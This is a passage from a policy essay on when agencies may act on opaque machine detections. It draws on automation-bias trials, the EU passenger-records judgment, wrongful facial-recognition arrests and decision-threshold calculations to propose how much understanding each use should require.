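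More recent evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. Half the doctors received unaltered suggestions. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. The doctors given unaltered suggestions scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy and the others about 73%, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

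The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice on three cases rather than the harm done by bad advice. The doctors were also reading case notes, not images. Still, they could ignore the suggestions and had been taught about AI's weaknesses, which is roughly the protection that NGA's training and labels offer. McMahon cites earlier studies in which some office workers let an AI tool's judgment replace their own, and he warns that the same habit could be catastrophic in intelligence.

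None of these people were intelligence analysts, and the effect on how an analyst reads a launcher photograph could be larger or smaller, but its direction is hard to doubt. A cue has more room to influence an analyst looking at a grey oblong under trees than one looking at a clear photograph of a launch tube. It will therefore matter most when the analyst most needs an independent view.

### Keeping the second look independent

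Analysts could record what they see before they learn what the model found. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who used an AI tool to look for abnormalities in X-rays. Some saw the tool's findings at the start, and others had to enter a provisional answer first. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and the extra step did not slow them down. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording a view first seems to protect the analyst's independence without making the final answer more accurate.

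For an assessment, that trade-off may be worthwhile. The agency already has the model's detection and needs to know what the photograph adds. If the analyst writes "vehicle, type unclear" and changes it to "launcher" after seeing the flag, the record shows how much of the judgment came from the model. But an analyst who finds a scene at the top of the queue already knows it was flagged. To prevent this, software would have to mix flagged and unflagged scenes and hide the model's boxes until the analyst had entered an answer.

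Blind second review avoids this problem by bringing in someone who hasn't seen the flag or the first analyst's conclusion. In the Mayfield case, the examiners who checked the match knew that a colleague had already made it, so their agreement added much less than it seemed to. For the launcher, an agency could give the reviewer the new photograph and nine photographs of similar roads that no model had flagged. If the reviewer picks out the same object, the flag cannot have influenced the choice. Reviewing one such set a night would also give the agency 270 unflagged photographs in a month, which it could use to measure how often its own analysts see launchers that aren't there.

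Blind review means examining ten photographs instead of one, and Hughes and colleagues warn that checking AI outputs by hand could use up all the time that AI saves. Blind review also can't catch an error that lies in the photograph itself, because a good decoy will fool a reviewer who doesn't know about the flag as easily as one who does.

An agency can also state in the product that a detection prompted the search, which stops a later analyst from counting the detection and the photograph as two separate discoveries. If the statement gives the number of flags analysts checked, readers can allow for the lookalikes that a large search turns up. The statement can be brief, because Hughes and colleagues recommend keeping the assessment readable for non-specialists and supplying technical detail on request.

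But disclosure does not help an analyst who has already interpreted a grey oblong as a launcher. Disclosure also depends on the analyst knowing that a model was involved. McMahon notes that analysts may not know, because machine learning now sorts and retrieves so much of the material that reaches them.

The remaining remedy is to remove the machine's output and ask whether the judgment still stands. This test works well on the written argument but badly on perception. Analysts who remove the machine's flag have already learned to see a launcher in the photograph, so they will probably feel sure that the judgment stands without it.

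Someone who never saw the flag should therefore apply the test, at least when the photograph is ambiguous. The first analyst's recorded view can show whether it is. If the analyst recognised a launcher before seeing the flag, the agency can skip the second review and disclose what prompted the search. If the analyst recognised it only afterwards, the photograph has not yet confirmed anything, and the agency should either hold the assessment for a blind review or state in it that the identification still rests partly on the model.

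## The bar on action against people

An analyst can write in an assessment that a launcher is likely to be at the roadside, and the minister who reads it can allow for the chance that it isn't. A border officer acting on a 78% probability must still either admit the traveller or refuse entry, and if the officer wrongly refuses, the traveller suffers all the harm. This is a good reason to require a higher probability before acting against someone, perhaps 95% instead of 78%. But the lead-only rule goes further and bars action on an unexplained detection alone, however likely the detection is to be correct.

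### Why a high probability may not be enough

In a standard puzzle in the philosophy of law, a bus injures a pedestrian. In one version, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody saw the bus, but the company runs 70% of the buses in town. The probability that the bus was the company's is the same in both versions, yet a court would accept the witness's evidence and would probably refuse to hold the company liable on its market share alone.

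In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) explain the difference through what they call sensitivity. Evidence is sensitive to a fact if it would probably have been different had the fact been different. If a red bus had hit the pedestrian, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company's market share would have been the same.

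The problem looks worse when the defendant is a person. Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, the organiser has sold only 100 tickets, and nobody has kept a stub. Each spectator is 90% likely to have climbed over the fence. But an organiser who could win on that figure alone would also win against the 100 who paid, and nothing they did could have prevented it. Enoch and Fisher, in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, connect this with incentives. The law gives people a reason to buy a ticket only if buying one changes what happens to them, and it would change nothing if courts ruled on the 90% figure alone.

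Critics reply that sensitivity has little to do with how often a court is right. A court that accepts witnesses who are 70% reliable but rejects statistical evidence that is 90% reliable will make more mistakes, and some of them will harm innocent people. Enoch has some sympathy with this objection. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, which he later wrote with others, doubts that knowledge as such should matter to the law and calls the opposite view "knowledge-fetishism". Courts are also inconsistent about rejecting statistical evidence. In 1980 a Michigan court held the rental company Hertz liable for damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo because Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

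The reply is strong when a court has to decide who pays for an accident, since somebody must bear the loss either way. It is weaker when a state decides whether to detain or exclude someone. The argument from incentives still applies there, because a traveller who can be turned away for belonging to a suspicious group gains nothing by obeying the law.

A detection of a person can be either individual or statistical evidence. A face-matching program responds to the person's own face, and if someone else had robbed the shop, the camera would have recorded a different face. A program that flags travellers for their route and method of payment responds to details that many innocent people share, so it would also have flagged an innocent traveller with the same booking. When a detection is unexplained, officials may not know which kind of evidence they have. Shaya's radar network relied partly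 on the ground around a vehicle. Similarly, a model that flags people could have learned to flag anyone from a certain district, and its error rates might still be good.

People also have an interest in contesting the reason for an action against them. If an officer tells a woman that she aroused suspicion by paying cash for a one-way ticket, she can explain that her card had expired and her mother is ill. If the officer has only a score, she doesn't know what to explain. This matters even when the model is right 95% of the time, because explaining themselves may be the only way the other 5% can show that the model is wrong about them.

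How much a person needs to know the reasons for a detection depends on the accusation. Someone accused of robbing a bank on a particular morning can produce an alibi without knowing how the police found them, but someone whom a model has classified as a likely terrorist can't, because they aren't accused of doing anything at a particular time. A person on a watchlist therefore needs the reasons more than a suspect in an ordinary crime does, although the suspect is much more likely to receive them.

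### The European judgment on passenger records

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave several of these concerns legal force in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). The case concerns a 2016 directive that requires airlines to send the booking records of everyone who flies between the EU and other countries to a national passenger information unit. The records include names, itineraries, means of payment and baggage. A Belgian human rights group challenged Belgium's version of the law in 2017, and the Belgian Constitutional Court put ten questions to the CJEU, as *A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* recounts.

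Each unit's software compares the records with databases of wanted people and objects, and with criteria that officials set in advance. An official in the unit reviews each hit and decides whether other authorities, such as the police, need to examine the passenger. According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, the software flagged 0.59% of all passengers in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11% of all passengers after human review. According to the CJEU, which drew on the same review, at least five out of six hits in 2018 and 2019 proved wrong.

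Those hits are useful leads because they narrow 1,000 people to six, but they would be terrible grounds for detention. Reviewers have decided only that even the one passenger they keep is worth a closer look, so the figures don't show how many of those passengers had committed a crime.

The CJEU upheld the directive, but only by reading strict limits into it. A unit may pass on a hit only after an official has reviewed it individually. The official must drop the hit unless the review gives grounds for a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. States must give reviewers objective criteria for this, and the units must document what they did. The police may not base a decision that significantly affects someone solely on the automated result, and where the reviewer and the software disagree, they must give preference to the reviewer. These limits are much stricter than the British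 rule for intelligence services, under which an official needs only an opportunity to overrule the machine.

The criteria must also cover circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. Most detectors have no equivalent. A model trained to detect launchers learns what launchers look like, but it is not designed to list the features that suggest an object is a crane instead.

Because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, the CJEU holds that units may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The court adds that if nobody can tell why a program produced a hit, the reviewer has nothing to check, so human review could become redundant. The passenger may also lose the right to an effective remedy, since someone who can't find out why a program flagged them will struggle to prove that it discriminated.

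If a passenger has a police file, a reviewer could look there for evidence without knowing why the program produced a hit, as an analyst does with an optical photograph. But if there is no file, the reviewer may have little except the booking record that the software has already processed. The CJEU is right that a review without reasons would then add almost nothing.

However, the wording may not cover every opaque network. Engineers often train a neural network once, test it and then fix its weights. A government could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover such a network because it can't alter its own criteria. Yet a fixed network can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, so the CJEU's reasons apply equally to it. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the case, quotes both the definition and the reasoning about opacity but doesn't resolve the tension between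 them. An agency that wanted to follow the court's reasoning would treat both kinds of network alike.

Passengers must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and programs work to decide whether to go to court, though officials need not show them the criteria at that stage. In court, passengers must have the chance to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria, unless this would threaten state security. Even then, the judge must be able to see everything. Intelligence agencies would invoke the state security exception in nearly every case.

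States have applied the judgment slowly and unevenly. An administrative court in Wiesbaden ruled in December 2022 that the German federal police were processing passenger records unlawfully, and the Belgian Constitutional Court annulled parts of Belgium's law in October 2023. In March 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, was still advising governments on how to change their laws, including which flights to cover and how long to keep records. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* places the judgment at the start of a series of legal challenges to the directive. These rulings and recommendations show that courts and regulators can formally enforce the limits, but not that officials now review each hit carefully.

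### Police facial recognition

American police forces have tried a lead-only rule on a large scale, without a general law like the EU's. Facial recognition software compares a picture from a crime scene (the probe image) with a database of photographs and returns the closest candidates. Many departments forbid officers to treat a candidate as a confirmed identification. A typical policy, published by the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), states that the process "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest or a search warrant. Probable cause, the constitutional standard for both, means roughly that the known facts give a reasonable basis for believing the person committed the crime.

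A calculation shows why the rule exists. Suppose a database contains ten million people and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. A search will return about ten innocent people. If the culprit is also in the database and the software finds him, a candidate picked at random from the 11 has about a 9% chance of being the right man. If he isn't in the database, all the candidates are innocent.

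Robert Williams was one of those innocent lookalikes. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, for stealing watches from a shop. The software had matched a still from the shop's security video to an old driving-licence photograph of him. The report sent to the detective was marked in capitals as an investigative lead only and not probable cause for arrest. Police still held Williams for about 30 hours.

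Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and Detroit settled in June 2024. The city paid him $300,000 and accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Officers may not arrest someone based only on a facial recognition match, or only on a match and a photo line-up that follows directly from it. Before they put the matched person in a line-up, they need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. The city also agreed to review its cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

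Elsewhere, officers often ignored similar rules. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15, in 12 states, had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence against them. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025), summarising the findings, reports that officers in most of the known wrongful arrests had also skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi. The Post could study only departments that had detailed records, so 15 out of 23 is not a national estimate.

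Supporters of the technology can fairly say that known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches. But the public cases, listed in the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, cannot be used to calculate an error rate. Officers often described a match in language that concealed the use of software, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, so some defendants may never have learned of it. Others may have pleaded guilty or gone free without finding out why police had picked them.

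### Witnesses who repeat the match

Most lead-only rules allow an arrest once officers have corroborated the match, which they can do most easily by showing the photograph to a witness. The witness's confirmation nearly repeats the software's comparison, though it can look like independent evidence.

In an ordinary line-up, police put a suspect among several other people who fit the general description. Suppose a witness would pick the suspect 60% of the time if he is guilty and 10% of the time if he is innocent. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, which would raise the chance of guilt for one of the 11 candidates in the earlier example from 9% to 38%. But software chooses a suspect because he looks like the person in the video. If the witness would pick such a lookalike 50% of the time even when he is innocent, being picked multiplies the odds by only 1.2 and raises the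 candidate's chance of guilt from 9% to about 11%. The witness may be honest and sound just as certain in both cases.

The witness in the Williams case, a security contractor, had not been in the shop. The contractor had watched the video and picked Williams's photograph from a set of six, repeating the software's comparison of the video with his face. Bank staff appear to have done something similar in Maryland. In a letter about Kimberlee Williams, who is not related to the Detroit case, the ACLU (2026) quotes a bank investigator's memo to police about how the bank had identified her. A facial recognition alert had produced her name, and someone had then compared arrest photographs with stills from the bank's cameras. The investigator presented this comparison as the step that identified her.

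A photograph can also replace a witness's weak memory. Police near St. Louis used facial recognition to look for the men who beat a security guard on a railway platform. The guard had a brain injury and had said he remembered almost nothing, but he chose the matched man, Christopher Gatlin, from a set of photographs after a detective prompted him. Gatlin spent more than a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case. Problematic witness statements contributed to six of the wrongful arrests the Post examined, according to *Arrested by AI* (2025), Slashdot's summary of the investigation.

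Detroit's requirement for independent evidence before a line-up deals with this directly. If police first find that a man's phone was near the shop or that he sold a stolen watch, a witness's choice adds to evidence that did not come from the software. Unlike the effect of a computer's ranking on fingerprint examiners, the lookalike problem can't be solved by hiding the software's result, because the search has already selected the innocent person most likely to fool the witness.

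### Cases and rules of 2026

In November, Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). A detective in Florence had used facial recognition to identify Alain Vizcay Osorio as the man who tried to cash a fraudulent cheque. Police arrested and jailed Osorio in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

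The department already had a lead-only policy, but breaking it doesn't by itself make an arrest unconstitutional. Meredith's ruling makes the rule a matter of constitutional law. At this stage, he also refused the detective qualified immunity, a defence that protects officials who have not violated clearly established law. The detective denies wrongdoing. The ruling only allows the case to continue, and other courts don't have to follow it.

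Meredith also found good reason to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had explained fully how he came to suspect Osorio. Several other cases of 2026 turn on the same problem, that a judge can check only what an officer discloses:

- **Ohio.** A detective had been warned that a match was only a lead, but told a judge that police had "received an identification" from a "Fusion center" (an office where agencies share intelligence). He did not mention facial recognition, or that the search had returned photographs of several people. This account comes from NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a summary of a brief by defence lawyers and civil liberties groups.
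- **Florida.** Police arrested Robert Dillon at home on an accusation of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. He lives in Fort Myers, on the other side of the state. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), the warrant application left out the poor quality of the probe image and a search of number-plate records that had found no sign of his vehicles in the area.
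- **North Dakota.** US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting four children, on a warrant that police in Fargo had obtained, and she spent six months in jail. Her lawsuit alleges that police used a match as probable cause without corroboration, as McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*.

The Florida and North Dakota accounts are allegations that no court has yet tested. If they are accurate, a judge's signature gave the suspects little protection. Judges are a useful check only if they learn that software produced the name, how good the picture was, and what evidence points away from the suspect.

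A case in Reno, Nevada, involved no such judge. An officer arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched Killinger's face to someone else's, even though he was carrying identity documents. In January 2026 the officer testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. By October the department's liability depended on how it trained its officers, as Burt (2026) reports in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*. The officer received the casino's match as somebody else's conclusion, much as a military unit receives a raw report labeled "possible launcher".

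Legislators are starting to write the rule into law. A committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill that would limit the use of matches in arrest warrants. Jones (2026), in *The Face of Criminality*, surveys state laws that require probable cause or restrict searches to serious crimes, and proposes special warrants to regulate the technology. A warrant to run a search would protect privacy, but a judge would grant it before anyone knew whom the search would identify, so a separate check would still be needed between the match and the arrest.

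### What carries over to secret intelligence work

The rules for passengers and for suspects sound alike, since both forbid action on a machine's output alone. They differ in what happens when an official breaks them, and secret intelligence work is different again:

| | EU passenger records | US police facial recognition | Secret intelligence work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the rule? | Data protection officers, national regulators and courts | Mainly the department, unless a court learns of the match | Mainly the agency and its overseers |
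| Does the person learn of the detection? | They must be able to understand how the system works in order to challenge a decision | Sometimes, often long after the arrest | Usually not |
| Does a court review the action? | It can, with access to all the evidence | A judge may see a warrant application; others may review the arrest later | For some steps, such as wiretaps, but often not for a watchlisting |

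The right-hand column shows that police breached written lead-only rules, so an intelligence agency can't assume that such a rule will work just because it is written down. Outsiders discovered the police breaches because arrests are public, defendants have lawyers and some defendants could prove they were elsewhere. Someone wrongly put on an agency's watchlist may notice only that officers keep questioning them at airports. A lack of complaints therefore doesn't show that an agency's analysts follow the rule.

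Secrecy also makes it easier to hide what started a case. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes prosecutions in which the defence sees the evidence police found later, such as a vehicle or a confession, while the algorithm that led police to the suspect stays undisclosed. Intelligence agencies have a stronger motive to hide the origin of a case because they want to protect their methods. Even the government's lawyers may not know where the information came from, as with the NSA's telephone tips.

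A newer programme shows how officials can get around the bar without technically breaking it. The US Border Patrol analyses financial records and other data and passes tips to local police, who then pull over drivers they don't suspect of any specific crime, according to a 404 Media report that Cushing quotes on the website Techdirt. Without the tip, an officer who stops such a driver for a broken tail light would have let them go past. But the stop still appears to pass the test of whether a judgment holds without the machine's output, because the broken tail light is a legal ground that has nothing to do with the model.

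For action against people, an agency should therefore add to that test the condition that the evidence justifying the action bears on the suspicion the detection raised. A photograph of the driver handing over a weapon would meet this condition, but the tail light would not, because it is irrelevant to whether the driver is a smuggler or a terrorist.

Agencies can copy other parts of the police and passenger rules without making their methods public. They can define corroboration as Detroit does, so that a second look at the same face or the same booking doesn't count. They can also have a person outside the team that received the detection decide whether to watchlist or detain someone, and require the team to disclose the model's involvement and any evidence of innocence. The decision-maker would need the power to refuse, as the passenger units' reviewers have.

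The person's own chance to answer is harder to replace. A security-cleared lawyer could argue the case for someone who doesn't know they are on a list, but wouldn't know that a suspicious journey was a visit to a sick mother. If an agency can't reveal even the outline of its grounds for acting, it could choose steps that are easier to reverse, such as interviewing a traveller at the border instead of refusing entry. An interview at least gives the traveller a chance to explain the journey. The agency should also have someone regularly re-examine a random sample of old entries, since the people on the list can't ask for that themselves.

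## How stakes should set the required understanding

A border officer who interviews a traveller instead of refusing entry is gathering more information before taking drastic action. Similarly, a doctor who suspects a disease can send the patient home, order a test or start treatment at once. In 1980, two American doctors published a method for determining when each option is best. An agency can apply this method to a detection to see how much of the decision the stakes alone can determine.

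### Ignore, check or act

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the patient's probability is below the lower threshold, treat without testing if it is above the higher one, and otherwise test and use the result to decide whether to treat.

The simplest case has no test. Let p be the probability that a detection is right, B the benefit of acting on a true detection and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting gains pB − (1 − p)C on average and ignoring the detection gains nothing, so the agency should act when

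p > C / (B + C).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version of the same formula, using different letters. It defines the benefit as the difference between treating and not treating someone who is ill. B therefore includes the harm of missing a case, which matters a great deal when the missed case is an attack.

Suppose that acting on a false detection does nine times as much harm as acting on a true one does good, so B = 1 and C = 9. Without a check, the agency should act only if p, the probability that the detection is true, is above 0.90.

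Now add a check, such as an optical photograph. It passes true detections at a rate s and false ones at a rate f, and it costs k. If the agency acts only on detections that pass, it gains psB − (1 − p)fC − k on average. That is better than either ignoring the detection or acting at once when p lies between

(fC + k) / (sB + fC) and ((1 − f)C − k) / ((1 − s)B + (1 − f)C).

With s = 0.9, f = 0.1 and k = 0.05, the agency should check when p is between about 0.53 and 0.98. A detection with a 92% chance of being right would justify action if no check were available, but if one is available, the agency should still check first. In the mobilisation example, a flag was right about 64% of the time. Acting on it at once would lose 2.6 on average, while checking it first would gain 0.2.

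The check is worth most when the choice between acting and ignoring is closest. At p = 0.90, the agency would gain nothing on average from acting or ignoring, and the photograph is worth up to 0.72. Decision analysts call this amount the value of information. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), a paper on safety engineering, uses it to judge whether to rely on a model that classifies X-ray images of welds. The paper also counts the risk of existing practice, which is never zero. An agency that rejects a detector should likewise ask how many launchers its analysts miss without one.

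A check that rarely passes false detections is worthwhile at a much lower p. If f falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the threshold for checking falls from 0.53 to about 0.14. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains this with likelihood ratios. A free check becomes worthwhile at the odds needed for action divided by s/f, and this drop in f raises s/f from 9 to 90.

Even this better check isn't enough for the peacetime flag, which was right about 8% of the time. A photograph that passed would raise the probability that the flag was right to 89%, just short of the 90% needed. If the agency orders a second check of the same quality and cost whenever the first one passes, checking becomes barely worthwhile, with an average gain of 0.01, but only if the two checks make mistakes independently.

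Checking also takes time. If the delay destroys a share d of the benefit, s(1 − d) replaces s in the formulas. In the first example, losing half the benefit narrows the range for checking to between 0.70 and 0.93. The range disappears when d reaches about 0.83. The agency must then either act at once or ignore the detection, and the threshold for acting is again 0.90. A check can therefore be worth a long delay when a mistaken action would do great harm.

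### When high stakes lower the bar

The probability required to act without a check depends on the ratio of C to B, so it would still be 0.90 if both were a thousand times larger. The range for checking would widen slightly, to between 0.50 and 0.99, because the burden of the check would hardly matter. Higher stakes call for a higher probability when the harm of a mistaken action grows, but a lower one when the harm of a missed threat grows. Official categories such as "high-impact" don't separate these two harms, although the waivers in the 2024 US framework partly allowed for the harm of failing to act.

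Missed threats matter especially in intelligence. *Towards a robust β research design* (2020) contrasts scientists, who mainly try to avoid asserting relationships that don't exist, with intelligence analysts, who mainly try not to miss a threat.

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, show how low the standard for a warning can be. They reconstructed the decision facing US Navy analysts in the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. From 27 November, American listening stations heard nothing from the Japanese aircraft carriers. The researchers divided the Pacific into triangles and recalculated every 12 hours where the carriers might be and what they might be heading for. In every period, Manila Bay was a much more likely target than Oahu, the island where Pearl Harbor lies. Even on 6 December, the researchers put the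 chance of an attack on Oahu within the next week at only about 2.5%.

Yet in their calculation the best decision was to issue an alert for Oahu on 2 December, when the probability of an attack was too small to show on their graph. They had set the loss from a surprise attack at 100,000 times the loss from issuing an alert, so an alert was worthwhile at any probability above one in 100,000.

They invented that ratio themselves. They found no record of how the commanders of 1941 weighed these consequences, and they say that only their "sense of history" justifies the figures. Taken literally as a standing policy, the ratio would also accept almost 100,000 false alerts for every attack caught. The calculation treats each false alert as equally harmful, but in practice people stop responding when there are too many. In July 2012, three intruders set off an alarm as they broke into the Y-12 nuclear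 facility in Tennessee. Security officers ignored it because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month.

The example still supports a separate, lower bar for warnings. On the evening when cloud hides the farmland, the analyst has only the radar flag. Suppose a precaution, such as moving aircraft away from the border, would save 50 times as much if the launcher is real as it would waste if it isn't. The precaution is then worth taking if the chance that the launcher is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. Even the peacetime flag clears that bar, though it would fall far short of justifying a strike. A lead-only rule that kept the flag from the minister would therefore be too strict, provided the warning states that nobody has confirmed the detection and gives the chance that it is right.

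Officials should ideally settle these ratios before a detection arrives, because fear of blame can change them. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues, 2015) adds two kinds of regret to the threshold model. A doctor who mainly fears failing to treat will treat at a lower probability of disease, while one who mainly fears doing harm will wait for a higher one. If regret alone drives the choice, the doctor ignores probabilities and has no use for a test. This theory about doctors, illustrated with prostate biopsies, does not measure how ministers behave, but an official who has decided to act whatever the photograph shows will likewise gain nothing from ordering it.

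*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Intelligence Analysis* (Ish, Ettinger and Ferris, 2021), a study by the research organisation RAND, found no defensible way to quantify the harm of a missed item, even for tools that only select what analysts read. A false alarm takes up analyst time, which an agency can measure. The study instead calculated what share of the useful items analysts would find for a given amount of reviewing. Under most conditions, the best setting flagged exactly as many items as the analysts could review. This approach works for the lowest tier because the agency has a fixed amount of analyst attention to allocate. It doesn't help with a strike or an arrest, where somebody has to compare the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a miss.

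### From a required probability to a required understanding

The threshold model requires only a probability, whatever its source. An unexplained detection with a 99% track record passes just as a clear photograph would. For a single decision, it doesn't matter whether the probability is well established or a rough average of several possibilities, because only the average enters the formula. An agency that requires understanding therefore needs another reason, and there are good ones when the probability is doubtful, when many cases share the same error, and when the harm can't be undone.

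#### When the probability is doubtful

Suppose a detector's flags are right 97% of the time in terrain like that of its tests and 30% of the time elsewhere. An analyst who can't tell which kind of terrain an image shows, and thinks both equally likely, has to use the average, about 64%. With B = 1, C = 9 and no check available, the analyst should ignore every flag and so gains nothing.

An analyst who knows the training data can tell the two kinds of image apart. She acts on the 97% flags, which gain her 0.70 each on average, and ignores the others. Averaged over all flags, her gain is 0.35 each, although the model and its outputs are the same. Her understanding works as another check because it divides one uncertain group of detections into two that deserve different treatment.

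Now suppose the action is a satellite pass, with a loss of only 0.05 if the flag is wrong. The bar falls to about 5%, and both kinds of flag clear it. Knowing the terrain wouldn't change the decision, so the agency shouldn't spend resources learning it. Stakes affect the required understanding by moving the bar, and more understanding is generally worth acquiring when it could move a detection across the bar.

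Such doubts are common because models that are accurate under training conditions often fail unexpectedly in real use, as Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. The doubts are also hard to remove by testing when the required accuracy is high. To show with 95% confidence that flags are right at least 90% of the time, testers need 29 consecutive correct flags. For 99% they need 299, and for 99.9% about 3,000. Few agencies will ever be able to confirm 3,000 flags of foreign missile launchers in the right terrain before the adversary changes its camouflage.

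As the potential harm from a mistaken action rises, a detector's track record soon becomes too weak to establish the required probability, but seeing a launch tube in the image can still establish it, because people's experience of recognising launch tubes in photographs doesn't depend on how often anyone has tested this detector.

In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan makes the most direct published case that higher stakes should raise the required understanding. She compares two image classifiers built in much the same way. One distinguishes melanoma from healthy moles, and the other is meant to tell from photographs of faces whether people are gay. Doctors already have good independent evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. The link between facial structure and sexual orientation is scientifically controversial,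 and people have used similar theories to justify persecution.

Sullivan concludes that models with more potential for harm need both more outside evidence connecting them to the world and more transparency about their inferences. The second classifier supports this. Its developers had hoped to find evidence about facial structure, but heat maps showed that it relied heavily on superficial features such as make-up and hairstyle, which its accuracy score alone would not have revealed.

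However, Sullivan is asking when a model can explain something, and states in a footnote that the argument doesn't concern deployment. The argument applies well to an assessment of why missiles are moving, but less directly to a decision about where to point a satellite, which doesn't require an explanation.

#### When errors are shared or permanent

Suppose a model flags 1,000 people for a watchlist and each flag has a 95% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, about 50 of the people are innocent, and almost certainly between 30 and 70. If a single hidden fault could affect every flag, there might instead be a 95% chance that all 1,000 flags are right and a 5% chance that all are wrong. The average number of innocent people is 50 in both cases, so the threshold model treats them the same.

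A government has good reason to care whether a model's errors share a cause. Wrongly listing 1,000 people from one district could destroy the government's relations with that district, and reviewers would find no correct case to compare the errors with. An error rate doesn't show whether errors have a common cause, but tests of what the model relies on might reveal it.

An agency can't assume that a model can safely replace a human analyst just because their error rates are the same. Ish and colleagues point out that people might struggle with poorly lit images and machines with crowded ones, which matters if the important targets appear in one kind of image. They add that a machine often reviews far more material than people did, so the same false alarm rate produces many more false alarms.

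The third argument concerns harm that can't be undone. If officials can discover and reverse most mistaken actions quickly, the average harm from a false detection might fall from 9 to 2, and the bar would fall from 0.90 to 0.67. A strike can't be reversed, so evidence that the detection is wrong is useful only if someone looks for it beforehand.

Within the model, irreversibility only makes C larger, so a high enough p would still justify action. But C would have to include a person's interest in answering the case against them, which a track record does not serve. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) notes that developers establish reliability for a model's record as a whole rather than for an individual decision, and that ordinary people can't be expected to evaluate that reliability.

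### What each use should require

The table below lists the minimum level of understanding that these arguments require for each use, on the scale from a bare score (level 0) to reasons that an analyst can check (level 4). A detection must also be probable enough for its use, because someone may understand a detection very well and know that it is probably wrong.

| Use of the detection | Least understanding required | Further condition |
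|---|---|---|
| Re-task a satellite | Level 0 for a short trial, level 1 for routine use | Record whether each flag proved right |
| Put a scene in an analyst's queue | Level 1 | Keep some time for scenes the model did not flag |
| Warn people who can take cheap, reversible precautions | Level 1 | Say that nobody has confirmed the detection |
| Send a raw report to units that can act on it | Level 2 | Give the test conditions, and forbid force on the report alone |
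| Search a person's records or interview them | Level 2 | A separate legal ground, and a limit on keeping the results |
| Support an assessment alongside other evidence | Level 2 | Show that the other evidence is independent |
| Serve as the only basis for an assessment | Level 3, or level 4 where an adversary may use decoys | State the error rates or the reasons |
| Arrest, watchlist or refuse entry to a person, or use lethal force | Level 4 | Reasons that come from outside the model and bear on the suspicion |

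A raw report requires more understanding of the detection than a warning does because its sender knows less about what will happen next. A warning proposes a precaution whose downsides are known, whereas a raw report may reach a unit for which a mistake would do far more harm than the sender imagined.

The last row would have prevented the arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, because the witness only repeated the software's comparison.

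The telephone tips that the NSA sent to the FBI are a harder case. Searching someone's records would require level 2, and nobody measured how often the tips were useful until 2006. Applying the table strictly would have stopped the FBI from checking any of them in the autumn of 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks. That would have been a serious drawback, given how much officials feared another attack. A better rule would allow a short trial, approved by someone outside the team, in which agents record the result of every tip from the first day. The FBI could then have learned within months how few of the tips were significant.

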